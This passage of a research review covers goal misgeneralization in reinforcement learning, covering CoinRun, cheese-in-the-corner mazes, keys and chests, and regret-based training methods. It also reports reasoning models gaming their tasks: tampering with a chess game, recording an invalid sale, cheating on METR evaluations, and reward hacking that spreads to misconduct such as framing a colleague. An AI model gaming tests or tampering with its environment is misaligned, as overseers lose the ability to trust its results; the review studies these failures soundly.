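In another environment, the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the reward function is identical to the performance function. After training, the researchers moved the bridge by one square. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points minus one for each step, but the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5. The agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall. This is a capability failure, and it shows up as a low score on the reward the agents trained on.

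An agent that learned the wrong goal also scores low on the training reward once the situation changes, even though it stays competent. The agent that walks to the empty corner is still penalised for each step and never collects its +1. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, outscores people in the same game it trained on. Researchers can tell the two problems apart by applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour. If the score is high, the reward is probably at fault, whereas a low score from a competent agent suggests that it learned the wrong goal. Some cases are hard to classify because nobody has settled what the reward would be in the new situation.

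The two failures also need different remedies. If the object-finding agent trains more with the target in new places, the reward penalises trips to the empty corner, but more training in CoastRunners would only make the boat better at circling. Leike and colleagues make the general point that an agent has no incentive to correct faults in its reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak algorithm may never find the loophole that a strong one exploits, so writing the reward correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

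*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models trained with reinforcement learning. The models that learned to cheat started doing so when their true reward, a separate measure of whether they had solved the task, levelled off or began to fall. A designer who watched only the training reward could have mistaken the cheating for progress.

OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its episodes. The researchers thought very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. But people can misjudge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators judged its success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp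 the object.

A mathematical result also limits how safe an imperfect reward can be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if a policy change that raises the return under one can never lower it under the other. If the agent may choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of policies makes useful unhackable pairs possible. The result for unrestricted policies shows that some policy change would do harm, but not that training will find it.

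### Reasoning models and their tests

The same problem affects reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a question in text before answering. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. "Win the game" was a safe objective for AlphaZero, which could only make legal moves, but it is incomplete for an agent that can also change the game.

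The chess test covered only one artificial setting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model working as a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested exploited its instructions or scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

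The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether it contributes to models gaming their tasks. In every pair, the trained model did so more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because so much of the training uses coding problems. Warning the models not to exploit particular features of a task, or allowing them to give up, substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

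Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated:

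| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range the tests can measure reliably. Based on other evidence, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. METR also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The boat's 20% lead over human players is similarly hard to interpret without first deciding whether circling counts as racing.

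Learning to exploit a reward can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Jose and Stastny independently reproduced it with an open model in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained the model on coding problems with a reward it could earn without solving them, then tested it in unrelated situations, including one where it could benefit by framing a colleague for misconduct. Models behaved worse on average across these tests after training, but only if they had learned to exploit the reward.

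When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in this case, it still learned to exploit it, but otherwise behaved much like models that had never learned to. This suggests that learning to exploit the reward worsens other behaviour partly because the model associates cheating with bad conduct in general. The remedy may not work for every model, since another group tried it and found no measurable benefit.

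Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward exploitation as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of it, even when challenged. But after the model had learned to exploit the reward, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to do so without the documents.

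## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

The boat in the lagoon scored well because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, but the reward in CoinRun is right. In this simple platform game, the agent gets 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. Agents trained on this reward have still learned to run past the coin.

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun, a game that tests how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates each level with its own layout of platforms, enemies and traps, and touching an obstacle kills the agent. The agent starts at the left end and the coin is at the right.

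### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it ran to the wall at the right-hand end and got the coin only if it happened to run into it on the way. Reaching the wall without the coin doesn't end the level. In *CoinRun videos*, a page that accompanies Shah and colleagues' paper, a similar agent reaches the end, runs out of time and gets a reward of 0.

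The 2021 preprint calls this an objective robustness failure, and the expanded 2022 version, with Langosco as first author, calls it goal misgeneralization. Both versions also report agents that learned the wrong goal in mazes and in a game with keys and chests.

The coin and the end of the level always came together in training, so it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin. Koch and colleagues respond that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. More realistic training environments are also likely to contain features that accompany the reward in training but not later.

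### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs through every level picks up some coins on the way, so its score alone can't show whether it was heading for them. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested their agent with an invisible coin, which still gives 10 points but can only be collected by accident. An agent that steers toward the coins it sees should score much lower when the coin is invisible. The agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same in both tests.

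In this experiment, Shah and colleagues also replicated the original result with a different training algorithm, V-MPO instead of PPO. Their network had a memory, whereas the original agent chose each action from a single frame. They averaged their results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. The failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO, an unlucky random seed or a lack of memory.

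Agents very often collect the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the end of the level, collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels.

With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the trained agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may simply have survived longer because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An invisible coin makes a better baseline because the same agent, with the same skill at dodging monsters, plays in both tests.

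Researchers can also check that a low score doesn't come from incompetence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this in their own tests by scoring each policy on the proxy goal as well as on the reward.

### A few moved coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, the agents ran past the coin to the end only about a third as often as before.

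The reward at stake was small. If a policy that always runs right picks up 59% of moved coins by accident, it misses 41% of them. With moved coins in 2% of training levels, ignoring them costs on average

$$0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 \approx 0.08$$

points per level, out of a possible 10. A designer looking at the training score would hardly notice the difference, but it was enough to change what most agents did in the test.

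The agents trained with some moved coins also died or got stuck more often. One untested explanation is that they learned from the rare levels that running right was sometimes a mistake but got little practice at reaching coins in awkward places.

Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth. In the test, the agent collected coins throughout the level, including in the left half, where it had never seen one. It was enough that running straight to the wall sometimes missed the coin during training, so training doesn't have to cover every place where the coin might later appear.

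### Two different proxies in one agent

In ordinary levels, both "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" describe what the agent does. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what the critic and the policy had each learned.

To test the critic, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's estimates of future return. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether the coin was visible made no detectable difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how much each pixel influenced the estimate, and found that the wall at the end of the level had at least as much influence as the coin.

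To test the policy, they let the agent pass through the wall. If the policy had learned to go to the wall, the agent should have stopped there or turned back after passing it. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent moved on.

The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. The two can differ because the critic guides the policy's training but doesn't choose actions. In the training levels, the coin always lay just before the wall and ended the episode, so the agent never reached a place where going to the wall and moving right required different actions.

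Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could learn a wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one. Checking the critic alone would not reveal the problem. The wall test also shows how much researchers' description of a proxy goal depends on which tests they run, since moving the coin could not have distinguished these two proxy goals.

### Does the network register the coin?

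An agent that runs past the coin might recognise it, or might not distinguish it from the background at all. An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), examined an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. One feature of its network appeared to detect coins, and the critic seemed to give them a positive value, but in those levels a coin always meant that the end was near. On levels with moved coins, the critic generally gave the coin no positive value, and no single feature detected coins regardless of what surrounded them. The comparison is imperfect because the moved-coin levels came from a newer version of the game with slightly different graphics.

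In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a possible safeguard. They trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. When the first agent seemed uncertain about its next action, the expert chose for it. Across 1,000 levels with moved coins, the first agent collected more coins with this help than without it.

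The agent mostly called on the expert at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself, even though the coin was what had changed since training. Calling on the expert at random moments worked better than using any of the five uncertainty measures based on the agent's action probabilities. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did only about as well as random calls.

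To find out how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image, and the other the features from the agent's last layer before its output.

| Input to the network | Calls to the expert, coin present | Calls to the expert, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
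| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The network given the screen image learned to call the expert when a misplaced coin appeared. The network given the agent's internal features called the expert near ledges, where many of the moved coins were. This suggests that those features contain little or no information about the coin. Earlier layers may still detect the coin, as Hilton and colleagues' result suggests, but the information may be lost before the agent chooses an action.

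The answer affects how to classify the failure. Shah and colleagues require that the agent also be capable of the intended task, and an agent that can't recognise coins arguably isn't. They still include CoinRun among their examples, and missing information in one layer doesn't prove that the agent is incapable if a little more training would teach it to collect coins.

### Agent or device?

Koch and colleagues also wanted a precise way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They say that a policy has a goal only when this helps to predict its behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Finding a reward function that the policy maximises is not enough, because one always exists. A reward of +1 for whatever the policy does makes any behaviour look purposeful, even random twitching.

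Langosco and colleagues made this idea formal with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), *Agents and Devices*. The method compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device is a fixed rule that links each observation to an action, like a thermostat. An agent is a system that chooses whatever actions serve some objective. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. The two explanations give it the probabilities

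$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

where $R$ runs over the possible objectives and $d$ over the possible devices. The weights $\eta$ say how plausible each one is before anyone has seen the behaviour. Both explanations allow for some random moves. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

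$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

By this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its behaviour there better, on average, than the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible objective was to reach one particular accessible square, or to reach the target wherever it was. The possible devices could detect only what was directly in front of them: an empty square, a wall, the start or the target. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

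| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the target, which has not moved | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the target's old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the target wherever it stands | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the walk to the old square, the logarithms differ by 15.9, which makes the agent explanation about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. Once the destination is known, nearly every step follows from it. A device has to respond in the same way to every empty square, so under the device explanation a turn in open space can only be a random move.

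The policy with one memorised route made up to 50 random moves, each chosen from four options. Pure guessing would give $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, the same value as the device explanation. The label "device" therefore applies to behaviour that no goal explains, even if no simple rule explains it either.

The calculation can't distinguish a wrong goal from the right one, because it counts both the policy that walks to the old square and the one that walks to the target as agents. Only the reward distinguishes them, so the verdict depends on what counts as a low reward. That is debatable in CoinRun, where the standard agent still collects more than half the coins. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent can fall short of the best possible result without doing harm, and propose comparing it with what would have happened if nobody had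 deployed it. In CoinRun, that would be a score of 0, so the agent that misses the coin does no harm by this measure.

The researchers also wrote the scripts that produced the four behaviours in the table, so the test shows that the method works on clear cases. They acknowledge that choosing weights for the possible objectives is hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. A group of interacting agents also doesn't fit the division into agents and devices.

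It isn't obvious whether the method would classify the CoinRun policy as a device or an agent. A device could follow the rule "press right and jump when something is in the way", and the policy's behaviour at the passable wall fits that rule well. The policy's skill at avoiding enemies would need a longer list of rules, which makes the agent explanation more attractive. The classification would depend on how complicated a device the researchers were willing to consider.

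### Why an agent learns the proxy

Koch and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, some proxy must roughly track the reward in training, and the proxy and the reward must diverge in the new environment. Most real tasks need varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether the failure occurs therefore depends mainly on which goal the network and training method tend to produce.

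The researchers expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy is simpler. In CoinRun, the agent can move right by repeating little more than one action, but to find the coin, its network must recognise an object that covers only a few pixels.

A proxy also has an advantage if it gives the agent feedback more often. The coin brings a reward only once per level, at the end. But the critic learns to raise its estimate of future reward as the agent moves right and gets closer to the coin. With the discount rate of 0.999 that the researchers used, a coin 200 steps away is worth about 8.2 points and a coin 100 steps away about 9.0. Getting past an enemy also raises the expected return, because an agent that dies gets nothing. Steps to the right can therefore be reinforced throughout the level.

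The network is also more likely to rely on the proxy if the proxy is easy to predict and the reward is hard to predict directly. A larger network may be less prone to this failure because it can model the reward itself. Koch and colleagues compare the reliance on a proxy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly want things that used to help with that, such as food and friendship. A taste for high-calorie food helped our ancestors but now often leads to obesity.

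*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a summer-school discussion, suggests why training might favour simple goals. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's weights, so more combinations of weights produce it. With three weights, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to reach the plane. The post presents this as an untested guess. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions.

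Brown and Young found some support for that reply in their mazes. Agents trained first on one object and then on another kept some of their preference for the first. When the two objects shared a feature such as shape, the agents put much less value on the new object's other features than they otherwise would have. Something similar could happen in CoinRun, where an agent that learns early to run right soon collects nearly every coin in training and so has little error left from which to learn about the coin's appearance.

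### Letting a person choose between goals

Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the agent without giving it any rewards on the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), searches for several reward functions that all fit the training data but give different rewards in new situations. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit equally well. The new levels include scenes with a coin far from the end and scenes with an end but no coin, where the two rewards can differ.

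The agent first explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It went mainly right and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with situations from training that had or had not brought a reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the correct function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. In a "prudent" version without the human choice, it trained on the average of the two functions.

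| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves (baseline) | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. An agent that only picked up coins on its way right would not have turned back.

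The additional training lasted 100,000 steps, only 0.05% of the original 200 million. The agent therefore seems to have needed little practice to start collecting coins, which supports calling CoinRun a case of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition. The evidence would be stronger if Armstrong and colleagues had also trained a new network for 100,000 steps and shown that it did much worse.

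The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper doesn't report how well an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward would do. The method was tried on only one game, and outsiders can't easily check how ACE found the two functions because the algorithm is proprietary to a company, Aligned AI. The method also requires access to the new levels before the final test. A designer who has that access and can recognise the coin as the goal could often move some coins during training instead.

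Having a person choose also works only if one of the candidates is right and the pictures make the difference clear. It worked here because one picture showed the coin and the other showed the end of the level. A picture of the agent at the right-hand wall would fit both "go to the wall" and "keep moving right", so a person could not tell from it which of the two the agent would follow.

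## Cheese in the corner: which training levels teach the right goal

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to change what most agents did. Agents in mazes have been harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. The walls differed from level to level, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. After training on 100,000 mazes, it behaved like the imagined agent that walks to the empty corner of the small grid.

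### A larger region for the cheese

An obvious remedy is to vary the cheese's position a little during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, placing the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner that ranged from 1 to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used the location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner had already stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese.

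The discount rate of 0.999 may explain this, since ten wasted steps reduced a mouse's return by only about 1%. A mouse that heads for the top right and only then looks for the cheese will sometimes take a detour, but training hardly penalises these detours. They become long and frequent only when the region covers much of the maze.

### More keys than chests

Another of their tasks uses a maze with keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

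The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the delay lowered its discounted return. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened.

Collecting keys was an imperfect stand-in for the reward even in training, since a key earns nothing until the agent reaches a chest. It is a useful step that comes before the reward. The failure is milder than the mouse going to the corner, because the agent still opens chests and mostly wastes time.

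### What one network contains

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of the mouse agents, a network of 3.5 million weights that had trained with the cheese in the top right five-by-five-square region.

They first ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In each of these mazes, the cheese lay outside the training region, and the path to it split from the path to the corner at a point called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so "goes to the corner" is a poor description of this network.

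The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Always predicting that it would go for the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because that distance makes no difference to the return once the number of steps is known. Mini and colleagues take this effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby draws the mouse towards it. The evidence is thin, because leaving straight-line distance out of the model lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%.

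Two networks with smaller training regions, one and two squares across, never pursued cheese outside the top right corner area. So the mixture of goals depends on what training required. A mouse that had to find cheese within a five-by-five region learned to go both to nearby cheese and to the top right.

#### Tracking the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from image to action) form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at these and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To check that these channels track the cheese, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze and recorded whether the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere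 else. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information, since replacing them sometimes changed the move even when that position stayed the same.

The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value at a spot they chose, without changing any of the network's weights. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

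This control has limits. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is only about 1%, although the mouse can still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer towards. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

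#### Goal or perception?

The researchers also recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse then usually ignored the cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make the mouse seek the cheese more. When they did a similar calculation for the corner, adding the result drew the mouse further into the top right, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

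Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. But the channels may only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, which fits this more modest reading well. The artificial activation also acts like a false sighting of cheese, which the mouse sometimes ignores, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

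On either reading, the experiment bears on whether an agent that passes its target detects it at all, which CoinRun left open. This mouse's network encodes the cheese's position, yet the mouse still walks to the corner in many mazes. But the mouse had to locate cheese during training, if only within a small region. A network trained with cheese that never moved might well have no channels that encode its position.

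### Levels that separate two goals

These agents all trained in thousands of different mazes, but most of the variation between mazes did not help them learn the difference between cheese and corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues specify precisely which levels do. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under reward $R$, where $R$ is the intended goal and $\tilde R$ is the proxy goal.

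A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A mouse whose only goal is the corner therefore scores perfectly on them, however the walls are arranged.

A level is distinguishing if following the proxy can cost reward. More exactly, it is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ falls short of the best possible return under $R$ by more than $C$:

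$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C$$

Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are of this kind. One exception is a maze where walls seal off the cheese. No policy can earn any reward there, so training on it can't favour one goal over the other.

### How a mouse can ignore the cheese and lose 1%

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner gets the best possible return in 99% of the mazes and, at worst, nothing in the other 1%. Its average return in training is then at most 0.01 below the best possible.

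A training run that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best return, a loss of at most 1%, may produce a mouse that heads for the corner rather than the cheese. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, this mouse's return is 0 unless it happens to run into the cheese along the way.

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the general version. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share in use, and $\varepsilon$ the margin within which training finds the best return. All other levels are non-distinguishing. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies both

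$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for the mix of levels. In the example, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01 and $\beta$ is 1. The proof follows the same steps as the example: the policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, which adds up to no more than $\alpha$.

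The theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, but not how often it will. A share of distinguishing levels above $\varepsilon$ does not rule out this outcome, because a policy that follows the proxy may lose much less than 1 on each of those levels and still fall within the margin.

### Training against the worst level

The corner mouse does well in training because its failures are rare and the average hides them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose judging a policy by its worst levels. Their measure is expected regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

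$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

With a reward of 1 for the cheese and a discount rate of 0.999, a mouse that starts 20 moves from the cheese can get at most $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. If it goes to the corner and stays there, it gets 0 and has a regret of 0.98. If it reaches the cheese in 30 moves, it gets about 0.97 and has a regret of 0.01. When walls seal off the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so every policy has a regret of 0.

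Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

In practice, this takes two programs with opposing objectives. A selector chooses levels in which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent learns to go to the corner, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the selector tends to choose those mazes, however rare they were at the start.

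The second theorem states what this achieves. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest attainable, then on any mix of levels from the same set

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

The result no longer depends on the shares $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The proof uses the fact that the mouse sees the whole maze, so in principle a single policy could take the best route in every level and have a largest regret of 0. A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and hence in any mix of levels. The corner mouse has a regret of 0.98 in some mazes, so it is far from meeting this condition.

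Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible mix must meet the minimax condition. If the selector only finds levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the largest, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

A partial view weakens the guarantee further. If the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, the best policy for each version of the level goes straight to the correct door, but a mouse that can't see through doors will sometimes try the wrong one. It therefore has some regret however well it searches. Once its largest regret has fallen to the unavoidable minimum on the hardest levels, the minimax rule doesn't reward improvement on easier levels. An agent looking for a chair in an unfamiliar house constantly faces this problem.

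Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find an agent's weaknesses in the corner maze by picking the levels with the lowest return, which seems simpler than using regret. Many of the mazes this selected were impossible to solve. For most training mixes, the cheese was sealed off in about 80% of the selected mazes, compared with about 18% of ordinary random ones. As a result, the agents learned to do badly everywhere. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has zero regret. According to the review of these methods in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), scoring by regret favours levels at the limit of what the agent can do.

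### Three tasks, with few useful levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks to test how closely practice follows theory, all on 13-by-13 grids with random walls. They adapted the tasks from those of Langosco and colleagues but moved the special corner to the top left. In one task, the maze contains a dish that usually holds the cheese, and touching the dish or the cheese ends the episode.

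| Task | Rewarded | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The agents all learned by PPO and differed only in the choice of training levels.

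The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws each level at random from the mix. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It tests the agent on new random levels without training on them, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on levels from the store. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could produce many similar versions of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

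Both methods require the best possible return in a level, which is normally unknown. The researchers obtained it in two ways. In the realistic version, they used the highest return seen so far in that level. In the ideal version, they calculated the true maximum from the shortest paths, which is feasible only because the mazes are so simple.

#### How many distinguishing levels it took

With domain randomization, about 10% of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels before agents reliably went for the cheese in the corner task. The task with keys and chests also required about 10%, while 1% was enough in the dish task. Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels.

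In the corner task, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact maximum return, performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

By a rough count from the training settings, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million random levels over the 200 million training steps of the corner task, and only about 16 of them (0.001%) are distinguishing levels. Domain randomization draws about as many distinguishing levels but trains on each only once, while ACCEL can store them, vary them and return to them for as long as the agent does badly.

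The extra trials roughly double the computing time in the two cheese tasks, from about 40 to 80 minutes per training run. Training longer with domain randomization doesn't always close the gap. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents did gradually learn the right goal when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, they still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

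These thresholds depend on the details of the experiment. In the dish task, the agent's input showed the dish's position on six separate grids and the cheese's on only one, because the researchers wanted the dish to be easier to learn. When they showed each on one grid, all the methods did fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more grids for the dish made domain randomization perform much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

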